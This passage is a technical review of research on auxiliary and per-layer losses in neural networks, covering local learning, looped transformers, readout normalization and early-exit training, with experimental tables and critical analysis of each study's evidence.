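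Their experiments are less restricted. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they trained the first nine convolutional layers of a 34-layer network alone, then froze some of them and trained everything else.

| Layers frozen after the first stage | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 69.8 |
| 1 to 7 | 72.3 |
| 1 to 5 | 76.2 |
| 1 to 3 | 78.6 |
| 1 only | 79.9 |
| None (all layers trained together) | 79.3 |

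Each additional pair of layers allowed to readjust improved the result, up to about eight layers. The changes were small. The similarity between a neuron's weights before and after correction averaged about 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction. So the early layers had learned nearly the right features, but the remaining error lowered accuracy by almost ten points.

### What the layers of an image classifier do under each kind of training

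Sakamoto and Sato set out to explain the accuracy gap by comparing the layers themselves. In their layer-wise objective, fₖ is layer k, zₖ its state, gₖ its auxiliary head and sg a stop-gradient. With ℓ as the classification loss, training minimizes

ℓ(g₁(f₁(x)), y) + ℓ(g₂(f₂(sg[z₁])), y) + … + ℓ(gₙ(fₙ(sg[zₙ₋₁])), y).

For networks with skip connections, "layer" here means the smallest block that contains a skip connection. Every term in the objective uses the same label y, so every layer is trained toward the same target.

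Depth improved accuracy much less in the locally trained networks. Across VGG11, ResNet18 and ResNet50, three image classifiers of increasing depth, end-to-end training reached 91.5, 93.9 and 94.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Local training with a linear head on every layer reached 89.3, 89.3 and 89.9 percent.

Linear probes suggest why. In the end-to-end ResNet50, probe accuracy on test images improved gradually through the network. In the locally trained one, it jumped in the early layers and then stayed level. Both networks eventually separated their training images perfectly, so they differed in how well they handled new images.

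Sakamoto and Sato tested whether the upper layers of the locally trained network still received useful information but had failed to use it. They kept the layers up to the point where probe accuracy levelled off and retrained everything above them end-to-end. Accuracy rose from 89.9 to 90.8 percent, which closed less than a fifth of the gap to the 94.8 percent reached by the network they had trained end-to-end from the start. They interpret this as evidence that the early layers had lost information, but the experiment with frozen layers on CIFAR-100 shows that contaminated early features would produce the same result.

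Sakamoto and Sato then used the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) to test whether the layers play different roles. HSIC measures, across all pairs of examples, whether similar images also have similar states in a given layer. The score is close to zero when the state is independent of the image and rises as the two become more dependent. Unlike a linear probe, HSIC can detect nonlinear relationships. They computed a normalized version for each layer during training, once between the state and the image and once between the state and the label.

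In ResNet18, the middle layers behaved similarly under end-to-end and layer-wise training, with their dependence on both the image and the label declining over time. Under end-to-end training, the last layers stayed highly dependent on the label while their dependence on the image fell slightly, as they discarded details that the label didn't require. Under layer-wise training, both scores fell in the last layers too. Sakamoto and Sato conclude that only end-to-end training gives layers different roles.

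HSIC doesn't measure how easily a head can predict the label. In the locally trained network, dependence on the label declined without any loss of test accuracy. Two layers with similar scores could also be computing different things. Still, the finding is consistent with the probes, where the upper layers added almost nothing. The problem also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, a small five-layer network had similar HSIC curves and accuracy under both kinds of training. On CIFAR-10, the same network reached 62.5 percent accuracy when trained end-to-end and 59.2 percent when trained layer by layer. If the first layer can nearly solve the task, ignoring the later layers does little harm to accuracy.

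### Language models in two and four blocks

Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, tested local learning on larger language models than earlier work had, one with 125 million parameters and 12 transformer layers and one with 400 million parameters and 24 layers. They divided each model into K blocks of equal depth, with K = 1, 2 or 4. Each block receives a stop-gradient copy of the state below it and minimizes its own next-token prediction loss. The last block uses the model's real output head. Training minimizes the sum of the K losses, so K = 1 is ordinary end-to-end training.

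They compared two kinds of auxiliary head. The simple one has a multi-layer perceptron and a projection onto the vocabulary. The stronger one adds a full transformer layer in front, so it can also gather information from earlier positions.

The loss is in nats per token. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p nats, and the reported figure is the average over tokens the model did not train on. The end-to-end model with 125 million parameters had a loss of 2.771 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 16 for the correct token. A loss 0.1 nats higher means a probability about 10 percent lower.

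| Model and blocks | Simple head | Transformer head | Transformer head, first block also predicts two ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, two blocks | +0.046 | +0.028 | +0.017 |
| 125M, four blocks | +0.132 | +0.078 | +0.074 |
| 400M, two blocks | +0.041 | +0.032 | +0.027 |
| 400M, four blocks | +0.112 | +0.075 | +0.062 |

The numbers are gaps to the end-to-end model of the same size, measured at the real output head. Going from two blocks to four more than doubled every gap. The number of boundaries seems to matter more than the depth of each block. The small model with two blocks and the large model with four both have six layers per block, but their gaps with the simple head are 0.046 and 0.112.

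Moon and colleagues also tracked the loss of each block during training. With four blocks, the curves nearly coincided. The first block, a quarter of the network, did almost as well as the whole network, and the later blocks added little. They call this "representation myopia", because each block behaves like a separate next-token predictor and does little to prepare features for the next one. The transformer head recovered 39 to 41 percent of the gap in the smaller model and 22 to 33 percent in the larger. It lowered all four curves, but they stayed close together.

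This is the language-model counterpart of probe accuracy that jumps and then levels off. As Moon and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't directly show that any particular information was discarded. The curves also reflect computation done by the heads. In the smaller model with four blocks, a transformer head uses 0.24 billion operations per token, more than the 0.19 billion used by the three-layer block it trains. A more informative baseline would fit new heads of the same design at the same depths of the end-to-end model. If the losses of these heads fell steadily with depth, the flat pattern would clearly come from local training.

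The language results also make overfitting less likely as a full explanation. Laskin and colleagues suspected it was part of the problem for image classifiers, because their local methods did much better on training accuracy than on validation accuracy. Moon and colleagues trained their language models on 2.7 and 7.5 billion tokens from a sample of about 10 billion, so there was little need to repeat text.

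### Why predicting two tokens ahead helps only at the first boundary

If blocks are short-sighted because they only have to predict the next token, an obvious remedy is to make them predict later tokens too. Suppose a text reads "(see page" and continues with "12)". A block hardly needs information about the open bracket to predict the number, but it does need it to predict the closing bracket that follows. A loss on both tokens therefore encourages the block to pass that information on.

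Moon and colleagues added a second branch to the transformer head to predict two tokens ahead. Adding the branch only at the first block reduced the four-block gap from 0.078 to 0.074 nats in the smaller model and from 0.075 to 0.062 in the larger. Adding it at all three auxiliary heads increased the gap to 0.082 and 0.086, respectively.

In this last arrangement, the second token counted for 75 percent of the first block's loss, 50 percent of the second's and 25 percent of the third's. The first-block version used equal weights, so the two differ at the first block as well as the deeper ones. A third run on the smaller model is a cleaner comparison because it used equal weights at all three heads. Its gap was 0.085 nats, compared with 0.074 when only the first block had the extra target, so the deeper targets did the harm.

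Moon and colleagues suggest that the benefits and drawbacks of looking ahead change with depth. The token after next is harder to predict, so training for it uses capacity and makes the next-token prediction less precise. Early layers are followed by many others that can use the extra information and restore the lost precision, while layers near the output are followed by few. In the runs with decreasing weights, next-token loss fell from 3.087 nats at the first block to 2.858 at the third. This fits the explanation, but the later blocks also had more layers beneath them, so the change in weights may not be the only cause.

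The harm at deeper boundaries is better supported than the explanation for it. Each configuration used a single random seed, and a repeat of one two-block configuration suggested that runs ordinarily vary by about 0.0025 nats. The benefit at the first boundary is five times that variation in the larger model but only 0.004 nats in the smaller one.

Another forward-looking loss failed badly because it rewarded shortcuts that were useless to later layers. It required a block to pick out its own future states from a set of decoys. When the decoys came from the same text, the blocks learned to encode little except position, which was enough to find the right answer, and the final model's loss stalled at about 7.25 nats. Moon and colleagues then chose decoys from the same position in other texts and added back the next-token loss. The blocks solved this version by combining position with a rough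 fingerprint of the document. With a single boundary, the gap was 0.154 nats, larger than the simple head's gap with three boundaries.

### How far better local losses close the gap

Wang and colleagues tried to stop the loss of information directly. Their method, InfoPro, trains each block except the last to minimize

λ₁ × (error in reconstructing the image) + λ₂ × (error in predicting the label),

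where λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. The reconstruction term pays a block for keeping details that its own classifier can't use. They derived this as a practical substitute for a loss that would preserve information about the image while removing whatever is irrelevant to the label. They also tried a contrastive label loss, which pulls together states of images from the same class and pushes others apart.

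The table gives test error in percent for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, where end-to-end training reaches 7.37.

| Local loss | 2 blocks | 4 blocks | 8 blocks | 16 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 10.30 | 16.07 | 21.19 | 24.59 |
| Stronger head | 8.69 | 11.48 | 14.17 | 16.21 |
| Stronger head and reconstruction | 8.13 | 8.64 | 11.40 | 14.23 |
| Contrastive loss and reconstruction | 7.76 | 8.58 | 11.13 | 12.75 |

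The full method comes close to end-to-end training when the network is split into two blocks, but not when it is split into sixteen. On ImageNet, a 101-layer network split into two blocks had a slightly lower error than the same network trained end to end (21.85 percent against 22.03). So splitting a network into a few blocks doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy.

In every column, however, the stronger head reduced the error by more than the reconstruction term did. With sixteen blocks, the head lowered the error by 8.4 points and reconstruction by another 2.0. A stronger head also reduces the loss of information, because it can use clues that a linear head can't, so its larger effect doesn't show that lost information is only part of the problem. In Sakamoto and Sato's five-layer network, replacing the first layer's linear head with a two-layer one stopped its HSIC scores from declining during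 training.

Sakamoto and Sato also tried to preserve information, by rewarding each layer for a high HSIC score between its state and the image. The scores for both image and label rose in every layer, but test accuracy fell. Weaker versions of the reward brought no improvement. A layer can preserve all the information in its input by copying it unchanged, so the reward may have competed with learning useful features. The layers also remained alike, since their scores now rose together. If early features also need correction from later layers, that would help explain the failure, because a reward for keeping information doesn't identify which features are wrong.

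Stronger heads are an imperfect answer to this objection because a head with several layers does some of the work of the layers above. The block underneath then trains as part of a deeper network, which makes its training less local. Stronger heads also require more computation. In the four-block language model with 125 million parameters, transformer heads increased training computation by 78 percent. Moon and colleagues compared models trained on the same number of tokens, so the differences they report don't account for this extra computation.

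Scale also helps local learning somewhat. Going from 125 million to 400 million parameters narrowed the gap for all three designs with four blocks, but with two blocks the gap narrowed only for the simple head and widened for the other two. Because the larger model has a lower loss to begin with, the four-block gap with the simple head fell only from 4.8 to 4.6 percent of the loss. Two model sizes are too few to say whether the gap would disappear in models hundreds of times larger.

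### Why deep supervision is a milder case

None of these experiments tests deep supervision, where later losses still send gradients to earlier layers. If a layer discards information that a deeper layer could use, the deeper losses push it to restore that information. They can also correct slightly wrong features in the way Allen-Zhu and Li describe. The inner loss still rewards immediate prediction, but it is now only one of the losses training the layer.

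Laskin and colleagues tested a compromise called "overlapping" updates, in which neighbouring blocks share a layer so that some gradient crosses each boundary. Moon and colleagues give the best losses for the 6-million-parameter transformer as 3.62 nats with backpropagation, 3.76 with fully greedy updates and 3.66 with overlapping ones. Feedback from the next block alone closed about 70 percent of the gap between greedy updates and backpropagation, and about two-thirds of it in a somewhat larger transformer. Deep supervision lets gradients travel all the way to the first layer, so it should do at least as well if the inner losses have small weights.

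An inner loss with a large weight can still determine which way an early layer moves, as in the two-layer example worked by hand. Kerce trained inner layers to predict the next token, as Moon and colleagues did, but with small loss weights and no stop-gradient. Kerce's larger ablation effects and the nearly identical blocks of Moon and colleagues can therefore both be real. Joint training of early exits is a closer test of whether inner losses do harm when gradients can flow back.

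## The case that the target and the readout decide the result

Nearly all the inner layers in Kerce's experiment, and in that of Moon and colleagues, were trained to predict the next token, so the results may not hold for inner losses in general. On a third view, what a layer has to predict (the target) and which head turns its state into that prediction (the readout) matter more than whether the layer has a loss.

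If the target and the readout decide the result, layers that all predict the final answer should become similar, while layers that each predict a different step of a longer computation should not. A loss should also have no direct control over any property of the state that its head does not use. Moon and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of target matters, since two-token targets helped at the first block boundary but hurt at deeper ones. Most of the other evidence comes from looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly.

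### Looped transformers and ordinary depth

Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, a survey of these models, define them by a repeated update. An input stage produces a first state h₀, a block of layers F then computes

hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ) for r = 0, 1, …, R − 1,

and an output stage turns the last state into a prediction. A 12-layer block looped four times performs 48 layers of computation with the weights of 12. Every loop starts and ends with a state of the same format, so the end of a loop is a natural place for a loss, and a researcher can change the target there without changing the model.

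Results from these looped models carry over only partly to ordinary networks, where each layer has its own weights. A loss after the first loop trains the same weights that run in the last loop, so even a stop-gradient between loops could not confine its effect to one depth, whereas a loss at layer 1 of an ordinary network doesn't train layer 12. When loops share all their weights, they can behave differently only if they receive different states or a signal for the loop number. A target that makes the states alike may therefore do more damage in a looped model than in an ordinary one.

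*Inside the Loop* (2026) compared looped and ordinary models on a task that requires following a chain of links through a permutation. With identical training and the same effective depth, the looped models solved the task and the ordinary ones did not, despite having eight times as many parameters. The ordinary models succeeded only with a lower learning rate or with losses on their intermediate layers. The looped models needed no labels for the intermediate steps. In most runs they followed about one link per loop when they had enough loops, and several per loop when they did not. On this task, losses on intermediate layers were therefore more useful for ordinary models than for looped ones.

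Looped layers do behave like ordinary ones in how they affect a model's final state. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied Ouro, a language model that runs a stack of 48 layers four times. They estimated how a small change in the state at each point affects the final state. The effects of two uses of the same layer were no more similar (0.68, where 1 is identical) than those of pairs of layers in general (0.71). When they instead measured effects on the state at the end of the current loop, the pattern largely repeated from one loop to the next. A layer's effect on the final state therefore seems to depend more on its position in the computation than on whether its weights are also used elsewhere.

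### The same target at every loop

In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026) trained small transformers on questions about an artificial set of facts. Some questions take two steps, like "Who employs Ana's sister?", where the model has to find the sister before it can find her employer. The test uses two-step questions that were not in the training data. Niu's looped model applies three layers four times and normally has a loss only on its final output.

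In a side experiment, Niu added a next-token loss to every loop, using the same target for each. The cosine similarity between the states after the first and last loops rose from 0.47 to 0.82. Accuracy fell on both the training questions and the new combinations.

This kind of loss conflicts with solving the question in steps. Niu swapped states between questions in a version of the model with an added memory, and found that the first loop looks up the intermediate entity (here, the sister) and the second uses it to look up the answer. A loss that rewards only the employer's name after the first loop penalizes a state that holds the sister's name.

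Niu concludes that the diversity of targets across loops matters, not the presence of inner losses. However, the experiment only compares training on one shared target to training without inner losses. It doesn't test different targets, so the claim that diversity matters rests on other work. Niu also calls the run small and gives no figures for the drop in accuracy. Part of the rise in similarity is expected, because a head that reads every loop pushes all the states towards the format it can read.

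In larger models, loops can do different work even when they share a target. Ouro was trained to predict the next token at the end of every loop. Wang and Reid gave it the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is" and looked for words related to the state inside each loop. In the first loop they found only literal associations such as footwear. "Italy", which is not in the prompt, appeared in the second loop and remained in the last two. On ordinary text, though, the fourth loop left the top prediction unchanged for 92 percent of tokens.

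Le and colleagues describe two cases in which giving every loop the same target improved the final prediction. One is a reinforcement learning method that uses the reward for a finished answer to train every loop's predictions. With this method, a version of Ouro tuned for reasoning scored 86.0 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 71.6 percent when the reward trained only the last loop. The other case is a Gemma language model converted to run its layers twice.

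| Weight of the first loop's loss | Accuracy after loop 1 (%) | Accuracy after loop 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 42.1 | 52.4 |
| 0.05 | 46.0 | 52.6 |
| 0.30 | 48.5 | 52.2 |

The last loop's loss had a weight of 1 throughout. Raising the weight on the first loop's loss from 0.01 to 0.05 improved that loop's predictions by almost four points without making the final ones worse. Raising it to 0.30 made the final predictions 0.4 points worse, a difference small enough that it could be noise.

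A shared target may do harm only when the partial results aren't rough versions of the final one, which would reconcile these results with Niu's. *Looped Diffusion Transformer* (2026) trains an image generator to predict the same clean image after every loop. The shared target seems natural there because a blurry picture is a step towards a sharp one. The sister's name is a necessary step towards the employer's name, but not an approximation of it. Much of next-token prediction may be closer to the image case, which would explain why Ouro can tolerate a target that hurt Niu's model. No one has tested this explanation directly.

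### A different target for each loop

*Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (Shapiro, 2026) converts the middle 12 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small 24-layer language model, into a loop and gives each pass through the loop its own target. A learned connection feeds the output of the first six layers back in at the start of every pass after the first.

The task is to apply a rule several times. For example, a prompt might be "Ben passes to Max, Max passes to Eve, and Eve passes to Kai. Starting from Ben, who has the ball after three passes?" The loss trains the state to give Max after loop 1, Eve after loop 2 and Kai after loop 3. The same output head reads the state after every loop, so only the target changes between loops.

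For the last 1,000 training steps, Shapiro removed the intermediate labels and graded only the final answers. On new problems with one to four passes, 625 of 640 states (97.7 percent) still held the right name for their loop. Shapiro also ran the loop more times than a problem required. In 357 of the 384 extra states, the model had applied the rule again and moved on to the next name. It repeated the answer in only 1, whereas a model that had learned to find the answer and stop would have kept repeating it.

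The model also solved some problems at greater depths than it had trained on. A version with a larger set of names, trained with labels for up to 12 passes, was right 97.7 percent of the time at 12 passes, 70.3 percent at 18 and 10.9 percent at 22. Shapiro also repeated the experiment with the original weights frozen, training only 6 million added parameters instead of about 180 million. The two versions scored 83.8 and 84.0 percent across problems of 1 to 14 passes, so the method did not require retraining the whole block.

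This is good evidence that a training target can install a step-by-step computation that lasts after the target is removed, but weaker evidence that the computation would survive long training without the labels. The model trained without them for only a thousand steps, and it was already getting nearly all the answers right, so the final loss put little pressure on it to change its method. If that last stage mixed problems of different lengths, it also continued to reward one pass per loop, because the answer to a one-pass problem is what loop 1 should hold in a longer one.

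The labels may not have been necessary either, because the looped models in *Inside the Loop* learned a similar one-step-per-loop method without them. Shapiro also did not train a comparison model with the final answer as the target at every loop. Between them, Niu and Shapiro tested models with no inner target, with a shared target and with separate targets, but they used different models and tasks.

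The target also affects how people can use the finished model. In Ouro, the prediction after any loop is a usable guess at the next token, so the model can stop early. In Shapiro's model, the state after loop 2 holds the answer to a shorter problem, so stopping early or running too long gives the wrong answer. Shapiro had to set the number of loops by hand and reports that teaching the model to choose that number remains unsolved.

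Targets can differ between positions in the text as well as between loops. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) inserts blank positions between a mathematics question and its answer and runs the model over them several times. After the last loop, a loss trains each blank position to predict one particular token of a worked solution. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, the 3-billion-parameter model came within one point of the accuracy of a model that writes out its solution, and its reasoning phase was 2.5 times faster.

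Fan and colleagues also compared two readouts for these targets: the model's own output head, and a separate decoder that reads a group of positions and predicts the solution step token by token. The two did about equally well at 3 billion parameters, but the decoder did worse on smaller models. The readout therefore made a difference even though the worked solutions were the same. The comparison is imperfect because the decoder reads different groups after different loops, while the output head reads all of them after the last loop.

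### A non-token target in a network of ordinary depth

Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, tested an unusual inner target in a transformer with separate weights for each layer. The model, MaskGIT, generates images and videos by filling in hidden patches, each represented by one token from a fixed list. They wanted it to produce combinations of shape, size and colour that were absent from its training data. It did this poorly when trained with its normal loss on the tokens.

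The auxiliary loss is applied at chosen middle layers, where a small network reads the layer's states at some patches and predicts its states at others. The target states come from a slowly updated copy of the model, with a stop-gradient applied. The target is therefore a continuous vector instead of a token, and it differs by layer because each layer predicts states from its own depth.

The researchers varied which layers had this loss in a model that generates videos of moving cubes and spheres. They then checked how often the videos showed a combination of properties that differed from every training combination in at least two of them.

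| Layers with the inner loss | Accuracy on the new combination (%) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 26.35 |
| 6 | 27.61 |
| 7 and 9 | 36.62 |
| 6 and 8 | 38.16 |
| 7, 8, 9 and 11 | 47.25 |
| 6, 8 and 10 | 53.52 |
| 7, 9 and 11 | 56.27 |

These figures come from probes that classify the finished videos rather than the model's internal states, so they measure what the model can produce, not how readable its layers are.

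Much of the range from 26 to 56 percent follows the number of layers given the loss rather than their position. Sets of the same size differ by less than three points, while going from one layer to three doubles the accuracy. The set of four is the exception, scoring nine points below the best set of three. It adds layer 8 to layers 7, 9 and 11, so either the extra loss did harm or the scores vary a good deal between runs. Farid and colleagues treat the choice of layers as something to tune.

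Their ablations are more informative about specialization. They found the neurons that respond to a change in colour alone or shape alone, switched them off, and measured the drop in accuracy on new combinations.

| Model and neurons ablated | Drop when colour varies (points) | Drop when shape varies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| With inner loss, colour neurons | 38 | 5 |
| With inner loss, shape neurons | 6 | 41 |
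| Without inner loss, colour neurons | 18 | 15 |
| Without inner loss, shape neurons | 14 | 17 |

With the inner loss, each set of neurons mattered mainly for its own property, whereas without it, both sets mattered about equally for both properties. Farid and colleagues, unlike Kerce, located the relevant components in each model separately, so a mismatch in neuron numbering can't explain the difference. But they don't report accuracy before ablation, and accuracy can't fall as far in a model that starts lower.

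They attribute the improvement to the continuous target, and the rest of their study supports this. Generators whose main loss has continuous targets handled new combinations much better than those that predict tokens. But they didn't train a version of MaskGIT with token losses at the same middle layers, so some of the benefit could come from having any inner loss.

### What the output head can read at different depths

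The output head is the most common readout for inner losses in language models, and the logit lens uses it too. Wang and Reid applied the head to the inner states of three models that were trained differently. Ouro has a next-token loss at the end of each of its four loops. Huginn repeats a block of four layers, with two layers before the loop and two after it, and has a loss only on its final output. Qwen3.6-27B is an ordinary 64-layer transformer with the usual loss at the end. The table shows how often, over eight prompts, the head's top token matched the token the model went on to produce.

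| Model | Where in the network | Match with the token produced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro | Ends of loops, where the losses are | 64–71 |
| Ouro | Within loops | 1–7 |
| Huginn | Throughout 16 loops | 15–25 |
| Huginn | After the final two layers | 63 |
| Qwen | Layers 8 to 40 | At most 9 |

In Ouro, the hidden state is most readable where the losses were applied. On a larger sample of ordinary text, the head agreed with the model's final prediction for 92 percent of tokens at the end of the third loop. After 47 more layers, one layer before the end of the fourth loop, it agreed for only 71 percent. The layers within a loop probably work in a different format, and the last ones convert the result into the format the head was trained on. The drop in agreement cannot mean that the computation moved away from the answer and back in any useful sense.

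Huginn is harder to explain, since it has no loss inside the loop and yet its states are more readable than those in the middle of the other two models. Wang and Reid point out that its developers varied the number of loops at random during training. The output stage therefore had to work on states from many depths, which may have acted much like a loss at every loop. The effect would be weaker because two more layers normally process the state before the head reads it, and the logit lens skips them. If this is correct, readable inner states are not enough to show that a model had explicit inner losses.

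The models differ more in their probabilities than in their top tokens. At the ends of its loops, Ouro assigned an average probability of 0.61 to 0.65 to the token it eventually produced. Huginn's average was 0.02 to 0.045 from the third loop on, and Qwen's was 0.003 at layer 36. The three models also differ in size, data and design, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the losses. The sharp rises within Ouro are better evidence because only the depth changes.

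### The readout blind spot

A loss at every depth may still leave part of the state without direct supervision. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (Sharma and Vu, 2026) studies the simplest example, the state's overall size. Most language models normalize a state, dividing it by its size, before the output head reads it. After that, the states (3, 4) and (30, 40) are identical, so they give the same prediction and the same loss.

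Write ℓ(h) for the loss on a state h. If the head normalizes the state, then for every positive number α,

ℓ(αh) = ℓ(h).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on α, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to α must be zero. By the chain rule, at α = 1,

∇ℓ(h) · h = 0.

With a normalized readout, the gradient is at right angles to the state, so it can turn the state but contains no signal to lengthen or shorten it. In practice this holds only approximately, because normalization adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Sharma and Vu measured the part of the gradient that points along the state and found that it was about a hundred-millionth of the whole with a normalized readout and a few hundredths without normalization.

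This causes problems in a looped transformer, where the state's size affects later computation. Each layer normalizes its input, computes an update and adds it to the unnormalized state. The update depends on the state's direction and hardly at all on its size. If the update points partly along the state, the state grows with every loop and each update turns it less. An update of length 4 at right angles to a state of length 40 turns it by about 6 degrees, but the same update turns a state of length 40,000 by less than a hundredth of a degree. Because the head uses only the state's direction, the later loops have almost no effect on the prediction.

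The losses of later loops depend indirectly on the state's current size, because size affects how far the state will turn. Sharma and Vu estimate that this signal shrinks in proportion as the state grows, so it is weakest when the state is largest, which is also when the signal is most needed.

The experiments tested the idea on language models with 44 and 129 million parameters that apply a stack of layers four times. They varied whether the loss applied to only the last loop or to all four, and whether the head normalized the state. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, so lower is better. The table shows averages over three runs.

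| Loss on | Readout | State size, 44M | Perplexity, 44M | State size, 129M | Perplexity, 129M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last loop | Normalized | 5,674 | 5.40 | 5,997 | 4.88 |
| Last loop | Not normalized | 15 | 5.30 | 24 | 4.92 |
| Every loop | Normalized | 39,207 | 6.04 | 56,051 | 5.35 |
| Every loop | Not normalized | 44 | 5.38 | 77 | 4.92 |
| Every loop | Normalized, with a penalty on size | 17 | 5.44 | 22 | 4.91 |

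With a normalized readout, losses at every loop made the state about seven times larger in the smaller model and nine times larger in the bigger one, instead of controlling its size.

The perplexities are even more relevant to the third view. With a normalized readout, adding the inner losses raised perplexity from 5.40 to 6.04 in the smaller model and from 4.88 to 5.35 in the larger. Without normalization, but with the same targets and loss positions, it rose from 5.30 to 5.38 in the smaller model and did not change in the larger. Most of the harm to the final prediction therefore came from the readout, but someone who had tested only the normalized readout would have concluded that inner losses are seriously harmful.

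The readout also determined whether the later loops improved perplexity. In a separate evaluation of the smaller models with losses at every loop, perplexity was 5.58 after one loop and 5.59 after four when the readout was normalized. Without normalization, it improved from 5.14 to 4.94. The last three loops of the normalized model therefore showed layer redundancy, much like Moon and colleagues' blocks with their nearly identical loss curves. Here, however, a growing state caused the redundancy, and changing the readout removed it while every loop kept the same next-token target.

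Sharma and Vu propose three remedies. The head can read the inner loops without normalization and normalize only at the last loop, which gave perplexities of 5.42 and 4.93. Training can add a small penalty on the squared size of the state, which takes one line of code. Or the model can normalize the state between loops, so its size never builds up. They recommend the penalty as a simple starting point for anyone who wants to keep a normalized readout.

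Sharma and Vu deliberately left out normalization between loops in their experiments, and models that include it, such as Ouro, may avoid the problem altogether. They did confirm the blind spot in the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro, where multiplying the final state by anything from 0.1 to 10 barely changed the loss. They did not test ordinary transformers. The derivation still applies to those, including Kerce's model, whose auxiliary heads normalize the state first, but whether the blind spot does any harm there is unknown. Ordinary networks have less opportunity for runaway growth because they have a fixed number of layers with separate weights.

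Other readouts are insensitive to more of the state. Suppose a linear auxiliary head with weights W sorts states into ten classes. The gradient of its loss with respect to the state is Wᵀ(p − y), where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. This gradient is a linear combination of the ten rows of W, so if the state has 384 numbers, at least 374 independent directions receive no direct gradient from the head at that moment. The same limit applies to heads that predict a few chosen properties and are meant to make those properties readable. These heads may organize a small part of the state well but have no direct influence on the rest.

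### Readable states and the computation behind them

When a depth has its own next-token loss, training rewards it for giving a correct reading through the output head, so finding one shows little more than that the training worked. Fan and colleagues offer somewhat stronger evidence. When they read the blank positions through the output head, they found most of the worked solution, as expected, but also some probability on valid alternative steps that were not in the training solutions, which suggests that the positions hold more than a memorized copy of their targets.

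An unreadable state may be just as informative. The output head recovers almost nothing from the middle of Ouro's loops, but Wang and Reid found "Italy" there with the Jacobian lens. This lens first estimates how the state will affect a later one, then applies the output head to the result. It also misses information that is present but has no influence on the later state at that moment.

Readable content may also not last long. Wang and Reid tried to carry the "Italy" signal from the middle of one Ouro loop to the middle of the next with a linear map, but the signal was lost, although both loops represented the concept. They think each loop converts its conclusion into the token format that the loss rewards, and the next loop converts it back. Huginn, which has no loss at the boundary between loops, handled the boot riddle poorly, but on an easier prompt about the capital of the country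 famous for sushi, "Tokyo" became readable within the first few loops and stayed readable through all 16. However, Huginn also feeds its input back in at every loop, and when Wang and Reid cut off that input partway through, the answer became unreadable within one loop. So the missing loss alone can't explain why such content persists.

These conversions affect the results of interventions. Wang and Reid tried to change Ouro's answers by replacing an intermediate concept, such as a country, with another in the second, third and fourth loops. The answer changed as intended in 38 percent of trials, compared with 21 to 29 percent when they replaced the concept in only one of those loops. After a change in the second loop alone, the new answer often rose at first, but later loops then recomputed the original one from the prompt.

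Similarly, all 42 answers stayed correct when Wang and Reid deleted a concept by removing the single direction that represented it in the second loop. A researcher who deleted a dangerous concept this way might have concluded that the model didn't need it, or that the danger was gone. But removing the ten directions that best described the state in the same loop left only 6 of the 42 answers correct. Removing ten arbitrary directions left at least 87 percent correct, so the damage came from what the first ten contained. The later loops could rebuild one missing concept, but they depended on the rest of what the second loop had computed.

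## Whether early exits weaken the final layers

An early exit requires an inner layer to supply both a prediction and a useful state for the layers above. If per-layer losses make layers short-sighted, that state should become less useful and the final prediction should get worse. The other two views don't imply this. Early exits let researchers test it without the stop-gradients of local learning.

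### One extra classifier in an image network

In *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification* (2017), Huang, Chen and colleagues wanted a single network that could stop early on easy images and continue on hard ones. They tested the effect of an early exit by adding one intermediate classifier to a ResNet, at one of six evenly spaced depths, and giving its loss the same weight as the final classifier's. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the final classifier's accuracy by up to 7 percent relative to the same network without the extra classifier, and the drop was larger when the extra classifier was nearer the input.

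They suggested that the early features become suited to the nearby classifier and lose information that later layers need. Results from a second type of network, DenseNet, gave this some support. Each block of a ResNet adds its output to a running sum, and later layers receive only that sum. A DenseNet instead keeps each layer's output available to all later layers, so if one layer discards a detail, later layers can still get it from an earlier one. DenseNet's final accuracy barely depended on where the intermediate classifier was. *Channel selection using Gumbel Softmax* (2018) also found that intermediate classifiers tended to degrade a ResNet but not a DenseNet.

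DenseNets differ from ResNets in other ways too, and this comparison doesn't measure what the early features lost. But it is still a reason to worry about transformers, which add each layer's output to a running state as ResNets do.

### Three ways to train the same exits

Kubaty and colleagues compared three training regimes that differ in when the exits start to influence the rest of the network (the backbone). In the disjoint regime, they train the backbone on the output loss alone, freeze it, and then fit the exits, so the backbone's final prediction is the end-to-end baseline. In the joint regime, the backbone and exits train together from the start. In the mixed regime, which they propose, the backbone trains alone until it stops improving, then continues training with the exits.

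The table shows accuracy on ImageNet for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. An image leaves at the first exit whose confidence is high enough. The budget is the average computation allowed per image, as a share of the computation the full backbone uses.

| Regime | 25% budget | 50% budget | 75% budget | 100% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | 10.23 | 33.91 | 68.02 | 78.38 |
| Joint | 50.10 | 73.99 | 76.38 | 76.44 |
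| Mixed | 49.50 | 75.17 | 78.28 | 78.33 |

Joint training gained almost 40 points at a quarter of the budget and lost 1.9 at the full budget. Mixed training kept nearly all of the gain and lost only 0.05 points at the full budget. Both regimes finish with the same losses on the same exits, so their presence can't explain the difference.

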